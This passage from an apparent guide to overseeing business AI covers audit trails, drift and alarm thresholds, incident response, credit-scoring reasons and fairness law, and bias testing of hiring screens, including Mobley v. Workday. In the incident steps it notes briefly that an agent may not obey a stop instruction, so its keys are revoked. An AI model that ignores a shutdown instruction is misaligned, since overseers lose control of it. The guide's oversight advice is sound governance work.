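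The upper alarm can take months to detect a problem. Suppose a change to the model doubles the wrong refusals from 15 to 30 a month. Reviewers who catch 40% of them, and overturn 2% of the correct refusals, would overrule about 17 cases a month. The alarm would have a 38% chance of going off in the first month and a 76% chance within three. Lowering the threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, so the company also needs the random sample and the planted cases.

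Rates are the wrong tool for rare and costly errors. One payment to an unverified bank account should set off an alarm by itself.

An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence specifies a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, the event that requires them to step in, and how to escalate a problem. For the credit alarm, the example company names the head of credit and a deputy, either of whom can suspend the model the same day.

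### Changes that require a new review

An approval covers the system as it was at the time. Any change that calls for sorting a use again, such as a new model or new permissions, therefore needs a new approval before it goes live. New instructions or data need one too. Ojewale and colleagues recommend giving prompts, reference documents, tool settings and safety rules version numbers, and recording who changed each one and when. The version fields in the trail also help catch unannounced changes, because software can raise an alarm when an unfamiliar version number appears.

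When the model or its instructions change, the company can run 200 old cases with known answers through the old and new versions. If eight results differ, someone reads all eight. Comparing error rates isn't enough, because the new version might fix four errors and introduce four others that all affect the same kind of applicant.

The data a system receives can change without any decision by the company. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* treats drift detection, or checking whether incoming data still resemble earlier data, as one way to do the monitoring that the AI Act expects. If the share of credit applicants with no borrowing history rises from 5% to 15%, the model is scoring many people unlike most of those it was tested on.

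In an emergency, the company may make a change that reduces risk, such as removing access, and review it the next day. Giving an agent more access still needs review first.

### Suspending a use and correcting the outcomes

On 2 November, the baker's complaint leads the head of credit to record C-9312 and the wrong date of birth. The fault lies in bureau matching rule 5, which went live on 1 September and compares only names and towns. The company then takes these steps:

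1. Stop the tool. The head of credit switches off the scoring model, and staff assess applications themselves. At 20 minutes each, 48 applications a day take 16 hours, so the company needs two trained people on standby. To stop an agent, an administrator revokes its keys, since an instruction to stop may not work.
2. Preserve the evidence. The company pauses scheduled deletion and saves the model, settings and logs as they are.
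3. Find everyone affected. Since 1 September, rule 5 has handled 2,160 applications. A search of the stored reports finds 31 with the wrong date of birth, of which the company refused 19 and approved 12. The approvals matter too, because a stranger's good record may have led to a loan the applicant can't afford.
4. Correct the outcomes. A reviewer reassesses all 31 with the right reports, which takes about ten hours. The company contacts the applicants without waiting for them to complain, offers credit to those it should have approved, and corrects anything it passed on to others.
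5. Tell the people who need to know. Under the AI Act's future duties, a deployer that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the European Commission.
6. Restart only with approval. The new matching rule must handle all 31 cases correctly, as well as the usual test cases, before the person who approved the original launch signs again.

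The search in step 3 takes minutes because the trail includes the rule's version and the original reports. Without them, the company would have to reopen all 2,160 applications, which would take 720 hours at 20 minutes each.

### How audit trails fail

Some companies log everything but never read the logs, partly because it is hard to find one event in a mass of free text. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log of a simulated attack for a particular safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching a log with separate fields returned only the correct record. The comparison favors their system, because they wrote the questions themselves and compared it with a very basic log, but separate fields clearly help. A monthly drill can test whether people are able to use the audit trail. Someone from another team picks one refusal and one payment at random and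 tries to reconstruct each within half an hour.

Sometimes the supplier holds the logs and won't release them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control, so a company can meet that requirement and still be unable to explain a refusal. Data Protection Report suggests contracts that require suppliers to keep the data or return them. The company should also ask for a sample export before signing, and for notice before the supplier deletes anything. If the supplier won't agree, the company can still save everything it sends to the tool and receives from it. If it can't use those copies to answer the questions an audit trail must answer, the tool isn't fit for a use that needs full review.

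The third failure happens when an agent works through an employee's login. If it changes a supplier's bank details under an accounts clerk's name, the log attributes the change to the clerk, and a search for the agent's other changes finds nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when one agent passes a task to another, the log should record the requesting agent, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. When an employee gives an agent a task, the agent also needs its own account, and the record should name the employee separately as the person who requested or approved the work. For large payments, Bindschaedler and colleagues would also tie the approval to the specific action with a digital signature, because any program with access to the log could write a clerk's name in a text field.

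## Credit decisions

When the baker from the first section applies to buy a €9,000 oven on instalments, up to four AI tools handle her application. One reads the figures in her bank statements, and another checks her documents for signs of forgery. A scoring model then combines her figures with a credit bureau's report to predict whether she will repay. If her score reaches the company's cut-off of 550, she gets the oven at an interest rate that depends on the score. If it doesn't, a language model drafts a credit memo, which summarises the file for the reviewer who decides whether to refuse her. The memo has to leave out the score because reviewers make their own judgement before they see the score.

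The company's profit margin determines the cut-off. Suppose it earns €900 when a customer repays and loses €5,400 when one defaults. It breaks even at the default rate p where:

900 × (1 − p) = 5,400 × p, so p = 900 ÷ 6,300 = 14.3%

The company therefore refuses anyone whose chance of default is above about one in seven. Nearly six in seven of the applicants it narrowly refuses would have repaid, but it can't tell which ones. Those refusals follow its policy. A refusal is wrong if the company would have approved the applicant with correct data and a sound model, as with the baker, whose low score came from a default by someone with the same name.

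### Where the errors come from

Errors can occur before the scoring model runs. A document reader may count a transfer between two of the applicant's own accounts as income, or drop the minus sign from an overdraft. A fraud check may mistake a bank's new statement layout for a forgery, so the application never gets a score. The drafted memo can also contain errors, such as a second loan that appears nowhere in the file. Each figure in the memo should link to the page it came from, so the reviewer can check it in seconds.

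A model can also disadvantage a protected group through a proxy, a fact that stands in for a trait such as race. Earnest Operations, a US student lender, scored refinancing applicants partly on their college's Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which its former students default. This penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest dropped the variable from that model in September 2017 and denies the state's allegations. The Justice Department sued another lender, SouthEast, which until April 2021 used a threshold for the same rate to help decide which colleges' graduates could refinance.

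Proxies for a protected trait are hard to deal with because they may help to predict defaults. Two graduates with the same income, debts and payment record get different scores if one went to a college whose former students struggled to repay. Removing college from the inputs may not be enough, since postcode, employer and type of degree can carry much of the same information. A lender can test for this by training a second model to predict the protected trait from the scoring inputs. If it predicts the trait well, the lender should find out which of those inputs also affect the score.

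Models drift, or become less accurate, as applicants and the economy change. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) suggests tracking the delinquency rate in each score band. If the example company's model predicts that 12% of borrowers in the lowest approved band will default and 18% do, the company is losing money on the whole band. But defaults take months to appear, so the CFPB also suggests checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the validation data. Many lenders use the population stability index for this. For each category of applicant, they subtract the old share from the new one, multiply by the natural logarithm of new divided by old, and add up the results. For the earlier example, in which the share with no borrowing history rose from 5% to 15%, the index is:

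(0.15 − 0.05) × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.05) + (0.85 − 0.95) × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.95) = 0.12

A common rule of thumb is that a value above 0.1 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 means the model may need rebuilding.

Neither check covers the applicants the company refused, because the company never learns whether they would have repaid. If it retrains the model only on the 8,400 applicants it approves each year, the model learns little about the kinds of people the company has usually turned away, and keeps refusing them. The few such people who were approved are a poor guide to the rest, since they probably had something else in their favour, such as a large deposit.

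One remedy is to approve 100 randomly chosen applicants from just below the cut-off and see how many repay. If 20 default, the test costs the company €36,000 (80 × €900 − 20 × €5,400). The 95% interval for the true default rate would run from about 13% to 29%, so such applicants might still break even. If only five default, the company makes €58,500 and the interval runs from about 2% to 11%, which shows that the cut-off is too strict. The company should leave out anyone who clearly can't afford the repayments, because a default would hurt them too. A cheaper option is to buy later bureau data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although this misses people whom every lender refused.

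### Turning a score into reasons

An applicant refused credit in the US is entitled to the principal reasons for the refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires these to be factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The lender can pick the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a reference group. The CFPB accepts as the reference group either applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or all applicants. Suppose a caterer in Ohio applies to the example company for a $9,000 oven and scores 520. A negative shortfall in the table means she scored above the average on that factor.

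| Factor | Caterer's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 190 | 195 | 5 | 260 | 70 |
| Debt compared with income | 110 | 150 | 40 | 155 | 45 |
| Time in business | 90 | 100 | 10 | 105 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 130 | 110 | −20 | 120 | −10 |
| Total | 520 | 555 | 35 | 640 | 120 |

The caterer lost the most points on debt when compared with applicants who just passed, but on payment history when compared with all applicants. The CFPB accepts either answer, but which one she got would affect what she tried to improve. If she paid off enough debt to earn 150 points on that factor, she would score 560 and pass. If she raised her payment history to the 195 points typical of people who just pass, she would score 525 and fail again.

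Comparing an applicant with those who just passed is therefore more useful to someone who wants to reapply, and the example company does this for everyone. A lender that chose the comparison group case by case could pick whichever one gave the least embarrassing reason. The caterer's notice reads: "We refused your application because of (1) the amount of your debt compared with your income and (2) the short time you have been in business." She lost only five points for payment history, too few to make it a principal reason. The CFPB would accept "time in business" without "short", but adding it takes no extra effort.

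In this scorecard the points add up. In many machine-learning models the factors interact, so lenders often use Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors. These also depend on the reference applicant. Suppose an applicant has high debt and an irregular income, and high debt lowers the score by 60 points, but only for people with irregular income. If the reference applicant has low debt and a regular income, each factor accounts for 30 points. If the reference applicant's income is irregular too, debt accounts for all 60. The CFPB allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of its own two, so a lender with a complex model should compare its method with those two on a sample of refusals.

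The reasons must also match how the lender reached its decision. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passed the scoring but a reviewer refused her, they must come from what the reviewer considered. If a borderline case needed both the score and a review, they must come from both. A factor that triggers automatic refusal, such as bankruptcy, must appear on the notice. The drafted memo is not a safe source for these reasons, and neither is any other explanation from a language model.

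The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to disclose any credit score it used and up to four factors that lowered the score, or five in some cases. Those factors explain the bureau's score and don't replace the lender's own reasons. According to the Federal Reserve, an applicant who gets credit on materially worse terms may also be entitled to see the score.

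At Earnest, some denial notices gave the wrong reasons. Employees who refused an applicant chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of the menu left out some of the education factors that the models scored. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Software that generated reasons automatically sometimes failed to produce a specific one, and an employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see inside it. A company can avoid these errors by checking the menu whenever the model's inputs change and blocking the notice if the true reason isn't available.

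The notice rules are looser for some business borrowers. The example company's US sales to businesses would generally count as trade credit, in which a supplier finances the goods it sells, so the company could notify those applicants orally within a reasonable time. The consumer rules require notice within 30 days of a complete application, and the CFPB lets lenders follow them for business credit too. The example company does this because a single procedure is easier to get right.

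### US discrimination law after April 2026

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that such a practice could previously break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait.

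The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, because it bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws. NCLC, a consumer law group, replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Court had already accepted such claims, and that regulators had read the Act to allow them for 50 years. The CFPB concedes that congressional reports from the 1970s support the older reading, but gives more weight to the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit, and courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading.

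Two lawsuits challenge the rule, which rolls back fair lending protections. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, but didn't ask for a temporary block on it. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) is among the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Massachusetts case, so its view of the rule is not neutral.

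Federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing these claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). But borrowers can still bring them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, and under some state laws. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. For this reason, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep doing disparate-impact analysis. The example company takes no homes as security, so its main legal risk comes from state law.

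The April rule did not change lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular that, according to Krieg DeVault, had explained that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The duty remains because it comes from the regulation, and the official commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored. They can't avoid this by claiming that their model is too complicated to explain.

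Earnest's settlement shows what a state may demand. The company agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It must test its models for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep a record of each model's training data, settings, test results and dates of use. Massachusetts based part of its case on the federal Act, and a similar claim would now conflict with the CFPB's new reading. But the state also relied on its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB can't change.

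### EU rules on automated credit decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

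The Court of Justice applied the rule on automated decisions to credit bureaus in December 2023, in SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German bureau, had supplied the score a bank relied on to refuse a loan, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, an applicant might get no explanation, because the bureau would not count as having made a decision and the bank might not be able to explain the score. A reviewer who confirms nearly every score therefore does little to protect the applicant or the lender.

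In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. Providing only a formula isn't enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome may be. The calculation that took the caterer from 520 to 560 is an explanation of this kind. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

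The AI Act will add duties for high-risk credit systems from December 2027. The European Commission's draft guidelines sort the tools in a lending process as follows.

| What the tool does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scores a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Produces a bureau score that another company uses to decide on a loan | Yes |
| Assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in one process | Yes |
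| Sets only the price, even from an existing credit score | No |
| Mainly detects fraud, such as forged income statements | No, even if the credit assessment uses the result |
| Values the collateral | No |
| Helps applicants with the form, or handles complaints about a decision | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Scores a company from its accounts | No |

The draft covers only some credit scoring of small businesses. It treats sole traders as natural persons, but excludes a system that scores a small-business owner using only business data. The baker's file includes a personal credit bureau report, so a system that scores her should be in scope.

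The fraud exception is harder to defend from an applicant's point of view. A false fraud flag can block an application just as a low score can, and may leave a worse mark on the person's record. The Commission reasons that fraud tools look for anomalies rather than judge whether someone can repay, but that distinction matters little to an honest applicant whose payslip looks unusual. The example company therefore puts both its fraud check and its scoring model through full review.

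### What regulators expect of US banks

US banks follow separate guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, three regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

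SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing to cover. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. If a bank had handled the baker's application, the guidance would have covered the scoring model, but not the language model that drafted the memo or a rule that refuses every bankrupt applicant. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for the tools the guidance excludes.

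For models within its scope, the guidance describes sound practice. A bank should normally validate a model before first use. If the bank can't wait, it should limit its use of the model or watch the results more closely. Validation means examining the design, comparing predictions with real outcomes and monitoring performance over time. The people who challenge the model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. A bank that buys a model should validate it too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

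OCC (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. The three regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Until that request leads to any guidance, each bank has to devise its own tests for a drafted credit memo. The example company isn't a bank, but it can use SR 26-2's list of practices as a free checklist.

### Loan officers, algorithms and language models

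Human underwriters can be inconsistent, which lenders often cite in defense of scoring models. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override its model on both approval and price, with no written policy on exceptions and no set way of recording them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office found instances in which applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. It also alleges that Earnest built a later model partly to replicate those decisions, so the new model could have repeated the inconsistency.

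Automation did help Black-owned firms in one large US programme of pandemic loans to small businesses. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that traditional banks lent more to these firms after automating their loan processing. Lenders bore no credit risk on the loans, so the study is better evidence about automated paperwork than about automated scoring.

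The evidence from mortgages is less favourable. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same credit risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. In an earlier draft, the gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders than at face-to-face lenders. In the published version, the gap was similar at both for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller at online lenders only for some government-insured loans. Online applicants do not deal with a loan officer, but lenders can still charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

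More accurate prediction doesn't benefit all borrowers equally. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgage data and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning.

Language models pose a more direct risk because they may respond to information that a scorecard is never given. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave several models real loan applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate, and about 30 points higher for the same interest rate. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions closed the approval gap and narrowed the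 gap in interest rates.

Newer models may behave differently, and real files rarely state an applicant's race, though names and addresses can suggest it. The example company can still copy the method by running 200 old files through its memo-drafting model twice, changing only the name, and counting how often the summary becomes more negative.

### Reviewing a credit model

The review begins with validation. The company tests the model on applications from a later period than the training data, and on its own customers, because a model built from many lenders' records may rank oven buyers inaccurately. It also checks the document reader against figures that a person typed in from the originals, because even a good scoring model can't correct an income that the reader got wrong.

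Next, the company looks for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts defaults about as well but with a smaller gap between groups. Suppose 3,000 of its 12,000 applicants belong to a minority group, and each candidate model approves 8,400 of the 12,000.

| Model | Majority approved | Minority approved | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 74% | 58% | 420 (5.0%) |
| Without time at current address | 72% | 64% | 428 (5.1%) |
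| Without address or employment history | 71% | 67% | 546 (6.5%) |

Dropping time at current address from the model would let the company approve 180 more minority applicants, with eight extra defaults. Each extra default costs €6,300, including the profit the company would have made on a good loan, so the change would cost about €50,000 a year. The change may cost nothing, since chance alone could move the number of defaults by about 40 either way. The model without employment history would cost almost €800,000, which is much harder to justify. Both estimates are uncertain because the new models would approve some people whom the company has always refused and therefore has no repayment records for.

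The search needs data on race or sex that lenders often don't have. Regulation B restricts what a US lender may ask, with an exception for self-tests, and many lenders estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods instead. The CFPB worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders into "balancing of race", as National Law Review reports, and the April rule's new commentary also covers neutral factors that a lender chooses to advantage a group. A lender that picks a model to raise minority approvals might therefore face a federal claim, while one that ignores an alternative that is easy to adopt might face a state claim. The safer course is to remove factors that add little predictive value, record that reason, and take legal advice before choosing a less accurate model.

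A person re-examines every refusal at the example company, but some need more than the usual 20 minutes, such as those where the applicant has little borrowing history, the bureau report and the application disagree, or the fraud check has flagged the applicant. If the report and application disagree, the reviewer contacts the applicant before deciding. For a fraud flag, the reviewer looks at the original document and, if necessary, calls the employer or bank that issued it. Human judgement can be biased too, as the experiment with Italian and German bankers found, so the company also compares the reviewers' decisions across groups.

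Appeals go to someone who did not handle the refusal. The refusal letter explains how to appeal, which documents would help and when to expect an answer. If 180 of the 3,600 refused applicants appeal each year and each case takes 40 minutes, the work comes to 120 hours, or €4,800. The company checks successful appeals for a shared cause, as it does with complaints. If an appeal reveals a mistake in the credit bureau's file, the company should also report it to the bureau, because the next lender may otherwise refuse the applicant for the same reason.

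## Hiring screens

The example company receives 8,000 job applications a year, and software can reject applicants or rank them lower at several points before anyone at the company speaks to them. An applicant rejected by mistake, like the technician turned down because of his parental leave, is unlikely to discover the mistake, so the company has to look for it.

### Where software removes applicants

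Hiring systems can start excluding people before anyone applies. An advertising system that shows a vacancy to the people most likely to click on it may show it mostly to young men, because young men clicked on the previous advert. Women who never saw the advert don't appear in any of the company's figures. A sourcing tool that searches CV databases and social media for people to invite can exclude candidates in the same way.

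Applicants next answer knock-out questions, such as whether they have a driving licence or five years' experience, and the software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. This stage may not involve AI, but it is often the harshest. The usual fault is a requirement stricter than the job needs. For example, if technicians travel in pairs, only one has to drive, so requiring a licence from both needlessly excludes people who can't drive because of epilepsy or poor sight.

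CV ranking tools extract skills and experience from each application, compare them with the job description and produce a score. They can misread an unusual layout, or miss that "fitted ovens in restaurants" and "commissioned catering equipment" describe the same work.

Some employers then set an online assessment, such as a timed puzzle or a personality questionnaire. A timed puzzle partly measures how fast someone can use the screen, so a blind applicant using a screen reader may know every answer and still run out of time.

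In interviews, AI may score a recording of the applicant's answers, or it may ask the questions and leave the judgement to a recruiter. Both uses depend on speech recognition, which can mistranscribe someone with a strong accent or a stammer. In the EU, employers should avoid any product that claims to detect enthusiasm or nervousness. According to the European Commission, the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, whatever safeguards they have.

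### Why a ranking works as a rejection

When 80 people apply for a field technician's job, the recruiter reads the usual top 20 in the screening tool's ranking, and the other 60 get a rejection email without anyone having read their applications. This can happen even when the supplier truthfully says that its tool rejected no one and the recruiter truthfully says they read every application on the shortlist.

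A small scoring error can lose someone an interview. If the tool gives three points for each year of experience, the technician's two years of leave lower his score by six points out of 100. That might move him from 15th place to 30th when many applicants have similar scores.

The cut-off in a hiring ranking is wherever the recruiter stops reading, whereas the company set its credit cut-off at 550 in writing. The hiring cut-off therefore changes with the number of applicants and the recruiter's workload. The same CV could rank 12th in February and 35th in June. The company should log how far down each list its recruiters read, because that determines who is rejected in practice.

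### The selection-rate test

The standard check for bias compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass a stage. If the company's 8,000 applicants are 5,000 men and 3,000 women, and the screen advances 1,000 of the men and 450 of the women, the selection rates are 20% for men and 15% for women.

Men: 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20%

Women: 450 ÷ 3,000 = 15%

Ratio: 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75

US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is usually evidence of adverse impact. The company's screen falls below that threshold. It would have had to advance 480 women to reach 0.80, 30 more than it did, and 600 to give women the same rate as men.

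The ratio doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap. For that, the company divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. Overall, 1,450 of the 8,000 applicants advanced, or 18.1%, so:

z = (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ √[0.181 × 0.819 × (1/5,000 + 1/3,000)] = 5.6

Values beyond about 2 are unusual if the screen treats both groups alike, and a value of 5.6 would almost never occur by chance.

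Now suppose the company looks at only one office job, for which 10 of 50 men and 6 of 40 women advanced. The rates are still 20% and 15%, and the ratio is still 0.75, but z is only about 0.6. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. This doesn't mean the screen is fair, because 90 applicants are too few to show much either way.

The technician ranking has the same problem. With 400 applicants a year, in the same proportions and at the same rates, z would be about 1.3. The gap would pass the usual threshold only after about 970 applicants, or nearly two and a half years. The company can pool several years of data if the tool hasn't changed, but it also needs a check that works on small numbers, such as reading rejected applications.

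Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 20% of 50,000 men and 19% of 50,000 women advance, z is about 4 even though the ratio is 0.95, well above the usual 0.8 threshold. A company should always report both the ratio and z.

### What the test misses

Comparing only the first and last stages can hide a bad stage in the middle. Suppose the knock-out questions pass 2,000 of the 5,000 men and 900 of the 3,000 women, and the ranking then advances 1,000 of those men and 540 of those women. The overall rates are 20% and 18%, a ratio of 0.90. But the ratio for the knock-out questions alone is 0.75, and the women they removed don't benefit when the ranking advances a higher share of the remaining women than of the remaining men. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a fair overall result doesn't excuse a discriminatory stage.

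Single comparisons also miss combined groups. Take four groups of 1,000 applicants each, with these results:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Black | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Black women advance at 60% of the rate of Black men, even though comparisons by sex alone or race alone show no gap.

Disability is harder to test this way. Employers rarely know which applicants are disabled, and a puzzle that a blind applicant can't complete may be easy for someone who uses a wheelchair. Averaging their results would hide the blind applicant's problem. It is better to check whether each applicant can show what they can do, so the procedure has to include accommodation.

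The test doesn't measure whether the tool picks good technicians. A tool that chose people at random would pass easily. A wiring exam might fail the test and still be lawful in the US if the job requires knowledge of wiring and no equally good alternative has a smaller adverse effect.

### Language models, recruiters and AI interviewers

Researchers test language models for bias by giving them CVs that are identical except for a detail such as the name. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than others with comparable qualifications. At a fixed cut-off, these gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

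Rozado (2025, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*) asked 22 models to choose between two matched CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. All 22 favoured the CV with the woman's name. The models also tended to pick whichever CV came first in the prompt, which matters to a recruiter who pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot in alphabetical order.

An earlier experiment found the opposite gender bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used models that turn text into numbers to match CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. These models differ from chatbots, and the task was also different. A supplier's reassurance about one model is therefore weak evidence about another, so the company has to run the test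 with its own model, prompt and vacancies.

Models may also favour applicants who use AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models preferred CVs they had generated over human-written ones of similar quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half. This preference has nothing to do with a technician's work, and comparing results by sex or race might never reveal it.

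Human recruiters are a poor standard for judging AI hiring screens. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of that gap. Bias varies a good deal between employers, but a biased model sold to hundreds of them could put the same applicant at a disadvantage with all of them. Having a recruiter review a biased tool's recommendations may not help much, since people often follow them.

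The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. AI-led interviews produced 12% more job offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. The transcripts showed that the AI drew out more information relevant to the job. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

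In every group, though, human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the experiment supports letting software ask the questions but provides no evidence for letting it score the answers. Retention after a month is also a limited measure of how well a hire worked out. The jobs were in customer service, where a phone conversation resembles the work, so the result may not apply to technicians.

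### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on hiring software, which Derek Mobley brought against Workday in 2023, is about who is legally responsible for a rejection. Workday supplies HR software to employers, and its screening tools can score how well an application fits a vacancy.

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He claims that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and got none of them (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another rejected him for a job that he claims matched the one he was already doing there on contract. He alleges that the tools disadvantage applicants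 because of race, age and disability, and that some personality tests are likely to screen out people with depression.

A rejection email sent in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application. It doesn't show that AI made the decision, because a simple knock-out question would produce the same email.

#### The 2024 ruling

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint on 19 January 2024 because he hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). He then argued two more theories, one of which was that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

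On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted as plausible Mobley's theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using its tools. Federal discrimination law defines an employer to include its agents. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had given it part of an employer's traditional job, rejecting applicants or moving them towards an interview, and that its tools did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. Lin didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

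Workday argued that the law doesn't cover software vendors. Lin tested this with a hypothetical tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, with the vendor's knowledge but not the employers'. Because the employers didn't know, they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who reads CVs. The claims of intentional discrimination did not survive, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, so the case now concerns the tools' effects.

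#### The collective of applicants over 40

On 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. At this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, and the order's only consequence was that people could receive a notice.

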